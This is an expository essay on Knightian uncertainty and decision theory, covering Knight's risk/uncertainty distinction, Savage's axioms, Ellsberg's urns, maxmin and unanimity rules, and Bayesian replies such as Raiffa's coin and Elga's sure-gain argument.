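# Knightian uncertainty as an objection to Bayesian expected utility for agents

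## Knight's distinction and the Bayesian demand for precise probabilities

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty where the available evidence does not determine a single numerical probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty" to explain why businesses make profits. Economists and philosophers have since turned his distinction into an objection to Bayesian decision theory, the dominant account of rational choice. On that theory, a rational agent has a precise probability for every event that bears on its decisions. If the objection is sound, an agent can be rational without such probabilities. The dispute also matters to AI safety, where some researchers expect advanced AI systems to behave as Bayesian agents because they think any other way of choosing is self-defeating.

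### Expected utility and two arguments for precision

In its standard form the Bayesian account is the theory of subjective expected utility. The agent has one utility function *u*, which measures how much it values each outcome, and one probability distribution *p* of its own over the possible states of the world. The expected utility of an option *f* is

EU(*f*) = *p*(s₁) × *u*(*f*(s₁)) + *p*(s₂) × *u*(*f*(s₂)) + … + *p*(sₙ) × *u*(*f*(sₙ)),

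where *f*(s) is the outcome of the option in state s. The agent picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a manufacturer can extend her factory, which is worth 100 units of utility to her if demand rises and −40 if it does not, or leave the factory alone, which is worth 0 either way.

- If she gives rising demand a probability of 0.3: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−40) = +2, so she builds.
- If she gives it 0.25: 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (−40) = −5, so she does not.

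The break-even point is 2/7, or about 0.286. If a manufacturer can say only that the chance is between 1/5 and 2/5, she can't use the formula to decide. Bayesians hold that she should still have a precise probability, and they have two classic arguments for this.

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the first argument independently in the late 1920s. Both measured a belief by what a person would stake on it. De Finetti (1937) stated the argument in full in *La prévision*, and Gillies (2000) works through it step by step in *The subjective theory*. Mr B names a number *q* for an event. Ms A then chooses a stake *S*, positive or negative. B pays A *qS* and receives *S* if the event happens. A negative stake reverses the bet. Since B does not know which side he will take, he gains nothing by raising or lowering *q*. His *q* therefore measures his degree of belief.

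Suppose B names 0.6 for rain tomorrow and 0.6 for no rain. A sets a stake of £1 on each, so B pays £1.20 and gets £1 back whatever the weather. This is a sure loss, or Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to B but together lose money whatever happens. More generally, if exactly one of *n* events must occur, A can set an equal stake *S* on each and gain *S*(*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ − 1) in every case. She chooses a positive stake if B's numbers add up to more than 1 and a negative stake if they add up to less, so B is protected only if they add up to exactly 1. Similar reasoning covers the other axioms of probability. Conversely, if B's numbers obey the axioms, no choice of stakes can give him a sure loss.

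The argument assumes precision, because its rules require B to name one *q* and trade on either side of it. Gillies himself remarks that stock market dealers quote different prices for buying and selling. A person could do the same with bets, paying up to 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if demand rises, selling one for no less than 40p, and declining to trade in between. It takes a further argument to show that such a person loses anything by doing this. De Finetti acknowledged the idealization, calling exact numerical beliefs a fiction, though a fruitful one for anyone who wants to apply mathematics.

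In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage instead began with an agent's preferences among options and laid down conditions on them. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. The sure-thing principle, Savage's postulate P2, requires that a preference between two options does not depend on what happens in states where both have the same outcome. If two machines would earn the manufacturer the same amount during a war, her choice between them should not depend on whether that amount is large or small.

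Given these conditions and a few more technical ones, Savage proved that the agent chooses as if it maximized expected utility under a single probability distribution, and that its preferences determine this distribution uniquely. De Finetti had earlier derived subjective probabilities, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived expected utility for gambles whose odds the agent already knew (Gilboa and Marinacci 2011, *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*). Savage assumed neither probabilities nor utilities, which makes his theorem harder for a Knightian to answer than the earlier results. However, the theorem does not specify which probabilities the agent should have. The manufacturer who builds at 0.3 and a rival who holds back at 0.25 both satisfy all his conditions.

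### Knight's three types of probability

Knight wrote before any of this, and he wanted to explain why anyone makes a profit if, under perfect competition, rivals bid prices down until they just cover costs. He argued that neither change that everyone can foresee nor chance with odds that everyone knows is enough to explain it. For example, some champagne bottles burst, but a producer loses a nearly constant share of them, so the breakage becomes a fixed cost that the customer pays for along with labour and materials. A business too small to average out its own losses can pool them with other businesses, which is how fire insurance works. Insurable risk is therefore another cost, and since profit is the difference between cost and selling price, such risk cannot be its source.

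Chapter VII of the book sorts probability judgments into three types. A priori probability belongs to games of chance. Anyone can work out that a perfect die has one chance in six of showing a six, and Knight thought it "merely ridiculous" to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. Statistical probability applies to cases such as a building burning, where an insurer cannot calculate the chance from general principles and instead tabulates past fires among similar buildings. Those buildings are never quite alike, and the figure describes the group. Knight did not think anyone would confidently assert that a particular building "really" has some definite chance of burning on a particular day.

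Knight called the last type "estimates" and gave the example of a manufacturer considering a large expansion of his factory. The manufacturer "figures" on the proposal, takes account of whatever he can measure, and ends with a judgment. In such cases, Knight wrote, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

Knight stresses uniqueness because estimating a probability by counting requires many similar cases, and calculating one requires alternatives that are identical in every relevant respect. A manufacturer deciding whether to extend his factory has neither. Without similar cases to pool, nobody can convert his possible loss into a known insurance premium. He hires labour and buys materials at fixed rates now, and sells the product later for whatever it fetches. If he judged the future better than his competitors did, he keeps the difference. In the next chapter, Knight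 reserves the word "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the rest.

Knight did not think the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He held that nothing is absolutely unique, and that one could count how many factory extensions succeed and how many fail, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. One could also group a person's past judgments on all sorts of matters and count how often they were right. Knight believed that an "astounding number" of real decisions rest on a rough version of this.

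### What Knight said about choosing

Nothing so far implies that the manufacturer may choose without a probability, and here Knight sounds surprisingly close to a Bayesian. He describes an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to every black one, while another knows only that the urn holds both colours. Knight asks whether the chance of drawing red is "really" one half for the second man, and admits that the question leads to a logical impasse. He still says that the second man, if he has to bet, "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal".

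Knight writes more bluntly in Chapter VIII that whether anyone can measure the uncertainty makes "no difference for conduct" to someone who faces a single case. That person expresses his confidence as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels the same toward it as toward any other odds. Knight even offers "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty.

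Knight does qualify this by noting that people seldom face a decision in complete isolation and that, over a lifetime, errors in one judgment tend to offset errors in another. But these reservations concern how cases add up, and the agent still needs a number. Knight also insisted that a businessman estimates both the outcome and how far he can trust that estimate, and that his action depends as much on the second estimate as on the first. This is close to what later critics of Savage would say. Yet Knight combines the two estimates into a single number, describing the resulting degree of felt uncertainty as "a product of two probability ratios".

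### The dispute over what he meant

Economists have read Knight's book in incompatible ways, partly because of how it is written. Bhide reports in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that George Stigler, who studied under Knight at Chicago, found the part on uncertainty lacking in "substantive structure".

For decades most economists thought Knight was distinguishing events to which people can assign probabilities from events to which they cannot. Many dismissed the distinction because, on Savage's approach, people can always assign probabilities. LeRoy and Singell (1987) argue in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* that this is a misreading, and that Knight shared the modern view that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. They argue that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard (insured people take less care) or adverse selection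 (the worst risks are the keenest to buy cover).

The claim about subjective probabilities fits the urn and the "no difference for conduct" passage well. The claim about insurance is weaker, because Knight's explanation of why nobody can insure a business venture is that too few others resemble it. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, likewise attribute the failure to missing probabilities rather than to information that one party hides from the other. They cite Knight's remarks on Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, which would insure a business against the postponement of a coronation. He thought such premiums rested on "almost pure guesswork".

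Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, grant that Knight may have accepted subjective probabilities but think he was mainly concerned with a problem that arises before anyone assigns a probability, which is that the decision maker does not know what the possible outcomes are. On their reading, Knight's two estimates are two steps: the decision maker first judges, largely qualitatively, what might happen, and then assigns probabilities to those outcomes. An insurer and a homeowner agree on what it means for a house to burn down, but no such shared categories exist for a novel venture, so simple market contracts fail and firms run by people of good judgment take their place.

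If Langlois and Cosgel are right, Knight's worry is about the complete list of states that Savage took for granted. The text gives this reading some support. Knight makes it a condition of profitless competition that "all the alternative possibilities are known", and he mentions in passing occurrences so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. But the phrase they rely on, about "classifying instances", seems in context to concern grouping one factory extension with others, which is a different task from listing the ways in which this one might turn out.

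The economist John Kay defends the older reading in an essay on *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the book he wrote with Mervyn King. He regards LeRoy and Singell's paper as a rewriting of history, and says Knight and John Maynard Keynes both denied that a rational person has a probability for everything. He argues that rational people turn down most bets and that it is sensible to answer many questions with "I don't know". Kay thinks it meaningless to ask how probable it was that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

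Kay's case is much better for Keynes than for Knight. Keynes held that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. He also argued that Lloyd's willingness to quote a premium on almost anything does not show otherwise. As Feduzi and colleagues explain, an underwriter who insures at a given price shows only that he puts the probability below some figure, and he need not have a figure for the probability itself. Kay quotes nothing comparable from Knight. He does quote Knight's line that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all", but that line fits Knight's point about pooling and does not settle how a person should bet when pooling is impossible.

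### The objection in its modern form

The objection that now bears Knight's name therefore needs more than Knight supplied. It runs as follows.

1. For some events that matter to a decision, the evidence fixes no single probability.
2. A rational agent need not have beliefs more precise than its evidence supports.
3. An agent without precise beliefs may reasonably choose in a way that fits no single probability distribution.
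4. According to subjective expected utility theory, every such way of choosing is irrational.
5. So subjective expected utility theory is mistaken about what rationality requires.

This argument combines a thesis about belief, that the evidence does not fix a precise probability, with a thesis about preference, that reasonable choices do not reveal one. People who argue over Knightian uncertainty often shift from one to the other. The thesis about belief is the easier to defend. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a couple, John and Lisa, who are both 70, smoke, and have the same cholesterol and blood pressure readings. Five online calculators, consulted in May 2010, put John's ten-year risk of heart disease between 25 and 53 percent and Lisa's between 11 and 27 percent. This is a favourable case, because there are plenty of past patients to learn from. John could settle on 38 percent, but it is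 unclear how he would defend that figure to someone who had settled on 33. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that if he had a good reason, others ought to accept it too, and the probability would no longer be merely his own.

A Bayesian can concede nearly all of this. De Finetti and Savage admitted in a joint 1962 paper, discussed by Feduzi and colleagues, that people often cannot put a precise value on their own probabilities. Savage regarded this vagueness as a sometimes unpleasant fact that no new theory would remove. John still has to decide whether to buy the extra insurance, and a Bayesian would advise him to settle on a reasonable number and act on it consistently, much as Knight expected the man at the urn to do. The number is partly arbitrary, but that does not show that John would do better without one.

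The objection has to rest on the thesis about preference, which Knight does little to support. Its defenders need examples of choices that still look reasonable after reflection but that no assignment of probabilities could produce. Daniel Ellsberg proposed some in 1961, using bets on urns that lead many people to violate the sure-thing principle. Truman Bewley's 1986 theory gives up completeness instead. It allows that the manufacturer who puts the chance of rising demand between a fifth and two fifths may prefer neither building nor waiting, yet not be indifferent between them.

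## Ellsberg's urns and decision rules that use many probabilities

The urn in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each black or yellow. The bettor doesn't know how many of the 60 are black. Before drawing one ball at random, she must choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
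| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found that most people preferred I to II and IV to III. A minority preferred II to I and III to IV.

No single probability distribution fits the majority's choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the bettor's probabilities for red, black and yellow, and give $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0.

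- She prefers I to II, so *r* > *b*.
- She prefers IV to III, so *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*.

Changing her utilities would not reconcile her choices with expected utility, provided she would rather have $100 than nothing. A dislike of risk would not explain them either, because all four bets have the same two prizes. Her choices violate the sure-thing principle. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, which is $0 in both I and II and $100 in both III and IV, so yellow should not affect which bet she prefers in each pair.

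Making yellow a winning color changes the bettor's choice because she prefers known odds. Red wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, while black's chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so she bets on red. When yellow wins too, bet IV has a chance of exactly 2/3, while bet III's chance could be anything from 1/3 to 1, so she takes bet IV. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for her situation, in which several probability distributions seem reasonable and she has little confidence in any one of them. Economists now call her preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

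A simpler example uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown ratio. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn whichever colour wins. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black in the unknown urn would each have a probability below one half, which is impossible because the two must add up to one. Knight had expected a man in this position to bet as if the chances were equal, but Ellsberg's respondents did not. Many still chose the known urn when its winning colour had only 49 balls, so they were not just breaking ties.

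### Testing the axioms on people who understand them

Savage offered his axioms as maxims that a reasonable person would want to follow. People often fail to do what they want, so evidence that they break the axioms would not by itself have troubled him. Ellsberg therefore asked what people would choose after reflection. He presented his bets to economists and statisticians, many of them at his own seminars, and had those who broke the axioms reconsider their choices with the axioms in mind. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, while Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa, who later answered Ellsberg with an argument about a coin toss, broke them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself broke the axioms and stood by his choices after reflection.

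That was unusual for Savage, who had once broken the sure-thing principle in a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, then decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer. Ellsberg's urn did not persuade him to give up his theory, but in a 1962 letter to de Finetti he allowed that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, and admitted that he found it hard to think clearly about the subject.

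Ellsberg did not report how many respondents made each choice, and the bets were imaginary. But his respondents included some of the people who understood the axioms best, so confusion probably does not explain their choices. Their answers are decent evidence that informed reflection does not always lead people to follow Savage's axioms. They do not prove that the choices are rational, and Ellsberg claimed only that nobody was entitled to dismiss the choices as irrational.

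Fifty years later, Ellsberg wrote that the minority who deliberately choose the unknown odds are no less reasonable than people who avoid them, and that he had never thought of his subject as "ambiguity aversion". Anyone who thinks rationality requires caution about ambiguity therefore goes further than he did.

### Later experiments

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested more systematically whether reflection changes people's choices. They gave 29 subjects Allais's puzzle, in which people know all the odds but many still break the sure-thing principle. Those who broke the principle then read Savage's case for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When the subjects chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

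That experiment was small and its bets were hypothetical. When other researchers repeated it with 147 subjects and real payments, 60 subjects broke the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did so afterwards. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to following the principle, while 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to breaking it. Some may have deferred to whatever they had just read. Even so, a defender of Savage can't assume that people who break the principle will accept it once someone explains it.

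Ambiguity aversion may be weaker than the urns suggest. In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) replaced the balls with cards and varied the share of red cards to find two break-even points for each subject. At a share *r*₁ the subject is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and at *r*₂ between betting against red and betting against black. The sure-thing principle requires *r*₁ = *r*₂, and both equal 1/3 for someone who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely. A strongly ambiguity-averse subject has *r*₁ below 1/3, because she accepts worse odds on red to avoid betting on black, and *r*₂ above 1/3. To allay suspicion of a rigged deck, the experimenters counted out cards in front of the subjects and used a shuffling machine.

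Binmore and colleagues expected to find a good deal of ambiguity aversion, but about a third of their observations fell close to *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 1/3. In the model that fitted best, subjects strayed from that point at random, somewhat more often away from the ambiguous bet than towards it. Judged by *r*₁ alone, between 53 and 73 percent of observations in the three versions of the experiment would have counted as strongly ambiguity averse, roughly in line with the 60 to 70 percent that other studies commonly report. But many of the same subjects did not avoid ambiguity when two colours won. The pattern Ellsberg described therefore seems to depend a good deal on how experimenters present the bets and how much subjects trust them.

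*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus 2022) raises a more serious worry. In its experiment on 708 Americans, 55 percent preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a higher probability of winning. Ellsberg had defended ambiguity aversion partly by arguing that it does not lead people to choose options that are worse however the uncertainty turns out. If the same dislike of ambiguity drives both this preference and the choices people make at Ellsberg's urn, then some of the choices at Ellsberg's urn are hard to defend as reasonable. They are easier to defend if they follow from a rule that never picks such inferior bets.

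### Sets of priors

Several such rules replace the single distribution with a set of priors, a collection of probability distributions that together represent the agent's beliefs. For the three-colour urn, the natural set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability of *b* and yellow a probability of 2/3 − *b*, with *b* anywhere from 0 to 2/3. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. Black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while for red both are 1/3.

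The statistician Peter Walley interpreted these numbers as prices. An event's lower probability is the most that the agent will pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and its upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell one. For example, if she will pay at most 20p for a ticket on rising demand and sell one for no less than 40p, her lower probability for rising demand is 0.2 and her upper probability is 0.4.

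A set of priors represents the agent's beliefs, but she still needs a rule for choosing. Ellsberg proposed that she pick out one distribution as her best estimate and decide how far she trusts it, on a scale *ρ* from 0 to 1. She then gives each option *f* the index

*ρ* × est(*f*) + (1 − *ρ*) × min(*f*),

where est(*f*) is the option's expected utility on her best estimate and min(*f*) is its lowest expected utility across the set. She chooses the option with the highest index. Ellsberg's example gives $100 a utility of 6 and $0 a utility of 0, takes 1/3 for each colour as the best estimate, and sets *ρ* at 1/4.

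| Bet | Expected utility if black has probability *b* | Lowest value | Best estimate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II: black | 6*b* | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| III: red or yellow | 6(1 − *b*) | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| IV: black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any *ρ* below 1, the index ranks I above II and IV above III, which matches most people's preferences. If a few draws from the urn made the bettor more confident and raised *ρ* to 3/4, the indices of II and III would rise to 1.5 and 3.5, closer to those of I and IV. At *ρ* = 1 each pair ties, and she maximizes expected utility on her best estimate. In Ellsberg's view, she doubts her estimate and wants some protection in case it is wrong, but she is not a pessimist who believes the worst distribution is the true one.

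### The maxmin rule and independence

When *ρ* is 0, only the lowest values matter. This is the maxmin rule, under which the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set of priors is highest. If *C* is the set and EUₚ(*f*) is the expected utility of *f* under a prior *p*, she maximizes

V(*f*) = min EUₚ(*f*), taken over all *p* in *C*.

The four bets have maxmin values of 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the rule also produces the majority's choices. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule an axiomatic foundation, as Savage had done for expected utility. They proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if by the maxmin rule, with some utility function and some set of priors. Unless she is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine the set of priors uniquely.

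Their axioms include completeness and transitivity, but they weaken independence, which concerns options mixed by a lottery with known odds. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives option *f* or option *h*. Independence requires that she prefer *f* to *g* exactly when she prefers a coin toss between *f* and *h* to a coin toss between *g* and *h*, whatever *h* may be, and that the same hold for a biased coin. Like the sure-thing principle, it rests on the idea that something common to two options should not affect the choice between them. At the urn, it rules out the majority's choices in three steps:

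1. The bettor prefers I to II. By independence, she prefers a coin toss between I and a bet on yellow to a coin toss between II and a bet on yellow.
2. A coin toss between I and a bet on yellow gives her half a chance of $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and so does a coin toss between III and nothing. In the same way, a toss between II and a bet on yellow is equivalent to a toss between IV and nothing.
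3. She therefore prefers a toss between III and nothing to a toss between IV and nothing. By independence again, she prefers III to IV.

Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when *h* is constant, with the same outcome in every state. That allows step 3, where *h* is nothing, but blocks step 1, where *h* is a bet on yellow. They argue that full independence overlooks hedging. A coin toss between the black and yellow bets wins with probability 1/3 however many of the 60 balls are black, so mixing the two removes the ambiguity. If the bettor tosses between red and yellow instead, her chance of winning could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2. Someone who prefers red to black because its odds are known therefore has a reason to reverse that preference when each bet is mixed with yellow. Another of their axioms, uncertainty aversion, captures this preference for hedging. If she is indifferent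 between two options, she regards a mixture of them as at least as good as either.

### The unanimity rule and inertia

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops the completeness axiom. Under its unanimity rule, an agent prefers *f* to *g* only if EUₚ(*f*) is greater than EUₚ(*g*) for every prior *p* in her set. The rule still satisfies independence, because mixing *f* and *g* with the same third option shrinks the difference in their expected utilities under each prior without changing which is higher.

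The unanimity rule does not rank bet I against bet II, or bet III against bet IV. Bets I and III are better under the priors that give black a probability below 1/3, and bets II and IV are better under those that give it more. This is different from indifference. A bettor who was indifferent between red and black would choose black if that bet paid an extra dollar. Under the unanimity rule, the extra dollar does not settle the choice, because the red bet is still better under the priors that make black very unlikely.

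Bewley adds an inertia assumption to cover cases like this, under which the agent accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to her status quo. For the manufacturer who puts the chance of rising demand between 1/5 and 2/5, expanding the factory has an expected utility between −12 and +16 and leaving it alone has a utility of 0, so she has no preference between them. If her status quo is the existing factory, she leaves it as it is, but with the same beliefs and values she goes ahead with the expansion if she has already committed to it, even though she could cancel at no cost.

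At the urn, a bettor who already holds a ticket on red keeps it, and so does one who holds a ticket on black. If a bettor holds neither, the unanimity rule permits every combination of choices, including the majority's, the minority's and those that obey Savage's axioms. The rule therefore gives a weaker prediction of what most people do than the maxmin rule, but it is closer to Ellsberg's view of what is rational, since he thought both attitudes to ambiguity reasonable.

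### One set of priors behind both rules

An agent can use both rules together. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) calls a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. She has a preference relation of each kind. The objective relation satisfies independence but may be incomplete. The subjective relation is complete, because she has to decide, but satisfies only the weaker form of independence.

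Two further conditions connect the relations. Consistency requires that any preference she can justify to others also be one of her subjective preferences. Caution applies when she compares an uncertain option with a constant one, which can be a lottery with known odds. Unless she can justify the claim that the uncertain option is at least as good, she must subjectively regard the constant one as at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues proved that, given the other axioms, these conditions hold exactly when the two relations share one utility function and one set of priors, with the unanimity rule governing the objective relation and the maxmin rule the subjective one.

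The bettor can't prove to anyone that red is a better bet than black. But every prior in her set makes a bet on red exactly as good as a lottery with a known one-in-three chance of $100, so a cautious bettor would avoid black. Caution is a substantial extra assumption. If she instead required her final preferences to satisfy full independence, they would follow a single prior from the set, and she would maximize expected utility as Bayesians recommend. The evidence doesn't settle the choice between red and black, so the majority's pattern also depends on an attitude towards ambiguity.

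### Is the maxmin rule too cautious?

Critics often object that judging an option by its worst expected utility is unreasonable. A maxmin bettor whose set of probabilities includes every mixture the urn allows would pay nothing for a $100 ticket on black. People are rarely that cautious, and this extreme version of the rule did very badly in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues.

Gilboa and colleagues reply that the set in the original maxmin theorem is whatever set represents the agent's preferences, so it need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. If she drops caution but keeps consistency, she can apply the maxmin rule to a smaller set than the one that determines what she can justify. They add that even what counts as hard evidence is partly a matter of judgment, like the choice of a significance level in statistics.

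Ellsberg's index shows how this can work. Suppose the bettor moves every prior in her set a quarter of the way towards her best estimate. The chance of black now ranges from 1/12 to 7/12, and the lowest expected utility of bet II is 0.5, which is its index at *ρ* = 1/4. Ellsberg's rule is therefore the maxmin rule applied to a smaller set. The reply answers the charge that maxmin is too extreme, but it weakens the original motive for using many priors. The smaller set depends on how cautious she is as well as on her evidence, so she can no longer justify its boundaries by the evidence alone.

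Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) separate beliefs from caution in their smooth model. The agent gives each prior *p* a weight *μ*(*p*), with the weights adding up to 1, and values an option *f* by the sum of *μ*(*p*) × *φ*(EUₚ(*f*)) over the priors. The function *φ* represents her attitude to ambiguity. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all 60 unknown balls are black or that all are yellow, and let *φ* be the square root. Bet I is then worth √2, or about 1.41, while bet II is worth (√4 + √0)/2 = 1. Bet IV is worth √4 = 2, while bet III is worth (√2 + √6)/2, or about 1.93. She therefore prefers I to II and IV to III, as the majority do, but she takes more than the worst case into account. If *φ* were a straight line, she would maximize expected utility, and as *φ* becomes more sharply curved the model approaches the maxmin rule. Her preferences are complete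 but violate independence. The model requires a precise weight for every prior, and someone who doubts that the evidence fixes a precise probability for black has much the same reason to doubt that it fixes these weights.

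## Bayesian replies and the cost of ambiguity aversion

The weights in the smooth model suggest a simple Bayesian reply to Ellsberg. A bettor who can assign weights to the possible contents of the urn can also average over them to get an ordinary probability. The three-colour urn holds anything from 0 to 60 black balls. If she thinks each of these 61 numbers is equally likely, the average is 30, so she gives black a probability of 30/90, or 1/3, the same as red. In general, if each prior *p* has a weight *μ*(*p*), her probability for an event *E* is the sum of *μ*(*p*) × *p*(*E*), and she can use this probability to maximize expected utility.

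On this view, an agent's uncertainty about the odds still affects how she learns. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls and she thinks every ratio equally likely. She gives red a probability of 0.5, the same as for an urn she knows is half red. If she then draws a red ball and puts it back, her probability of red on the next draw rises to 0.67 for the unknown urn but stays at 0.5 for the known one. A Bayesian can therefore explain why the urns feel different without agreeing that the agent should bet differently on the first draw.

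The reply faces the same objection as the smooth model, that the evidence may not determine the weights. The manufacturer could also average over her interval from 1/5 to 2/5, but the average could fall on either side of her break-even point of 2/7, depending on the weights. The urn example makes the reply look better than it is, because the bettor knows nothing that distinguishes black from yellow and so has some reason to treat them alike. The manufacturer has no such symmetry. Savage himself saw little use in second-order probabilities. He pointed out that they average to a single number, which people who invoked them had hoped to avoid, and that doubts about them would lead to a third order, and so on without end.

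An agent with second-order probabilities can work out how to bet by averaging. To show that she ought to have these probabilities, Bayesians need an argument that she does worse without them.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa offered a Bayesian reply in 1961. In his example, a fair coin toss determines which of Ellsberg's bets the bettor holds. One package gives her bet I (red) on heads and bet IV (black or yellow) on tails. The other gives her bet II (black) on heads and bet III (red or yellow) on tails.

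| Ball drawn | Package of I and IV | Package of II and III |
|---|---|---|
| Red | wins on heads | wins on tails |
| Black | wins on tails | wins on heads |
| Yellow | wins on tails | wins on tails |

In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Bet I wins on red, II on black, III on red or yellow, and IV on black or yellow. Most people prefer I to II and IV to III. Raiffa considered an agent who chooses between two packages of these bets, with a fair coin deciding which bet in the package she gets. The first package gives her I on heads and IV on tails, and the second gives her II on heads and III on tails. If she has the usual preferences, she would rather hold the first package however the coin lands. But whatever the colour of the ball, each package wins with probability 1/2, so she has no reason to prefer either.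 Raiffa concluded that people with these preferences should give up at least one of them.

The maxmin rule gives different answers depending on whether the bettor considers the ball or the coin first. If she takes the ball as given and averages over the coin, both packages are worth 1/2. If she takes the coin as given, the lowest winning probabilities for bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging these within each package makes I and IV worth 1/2, and II and III worth 1/6. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, argues that both ways of evaluating a coin toss are legitimate, and that considering the coin first is more natural when the ball is drawn after the toss. The usual formal framework for ambiguity, which Gilboa and Schmeidler used for their theorem, puts the ball first. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) consider this fixed timing too restrictive.

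Both orders leave her with a problem. If she considers the coin first, she assigns a value of 1/6 to a package that wins half the time whatever is in the urn. If she considers the ball first, she is indifferent between the packages, but she must deny that if she would prefer one package after either result of the toss, she should prefer it overall. Defenders of maxmin accept this denial because they already restrict independence. The denial is more awkward when she sees the result of the toss before she has to decide.

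An agent can also use Raiffa's coin toss to turn the unknown urn into a 50–50 bet, by betting on red if the coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. She then seems to have no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Saito notes that she must be able to choose the colour herself, whereas Ellsberg's questions fixed it. She must also abide by the toss, which may be difficult if she slightly prefers red and the coin lands tails.

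### Refusing a certain gain

Ambiguity aversion can cost an agent money. Suppose she is offered bets on a different coin and knows only that its chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket on either side costs $0.50 and pays $1.10 if it wins. Assume that her utility is proportional to money. The expected gain from either ticket is then between −$0.06 and +$0.16, depending on the prior. A maxmin agent who considers each ticket on its own values it at −$0.06 and refuses it. She misses a certain gain of $0.10, because the two tickets together cost $1.00 and pay $1.10 however the coin lands. A Bayesian would always buy at least one ticket, because heads is worth buying at any probability above about 0.455 and tails is worth buying at any probability of heads below about 0.545.

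An agent who refuses both tickets forgoes a sure gain but does not suffer a sure loss. A bookmaker can't guarantee that she loses money through separate bets of this kind, because she accepts a bet only if its expected gain is positive under every prior in her set. The bets she accepts therefore have a positive total expected gain under every prior, so they can't add up to a loss in every state, as a Dutch book requires.

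Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that forgoing a sure gain is irrational too. He considers two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows that she will have to decide on A and then immediately on B, and that she will learn nothing about H in between. Accepting both guarantees her $5. An agent with a precise probability for H accepts A if it is below 60 percent and B if it is above 40 percent, so she always takes at least one. If her probability is instead an interval from 10 to 80 percent, many theories of imprecise probability permit her to refuse both.

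Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both bets. He asks the reader to imagine someone who does, and admits that he has no further argument for the premise. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose theory permits refusing both, had already accepted similar consequences.

Most of Elga's paper argues that no plausible rule for using imprecise probabilities prevents the double refusal. The agent could bet as if the probability of H were 45 percent, the midpoint of her interval. But then she would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which would be odd if her evidence is too vague to support an exact probability. She could instead narrow her interval to between 60 and 80 percent when she refuses A, and so accept B, but her refusal is no evidence about the weather.

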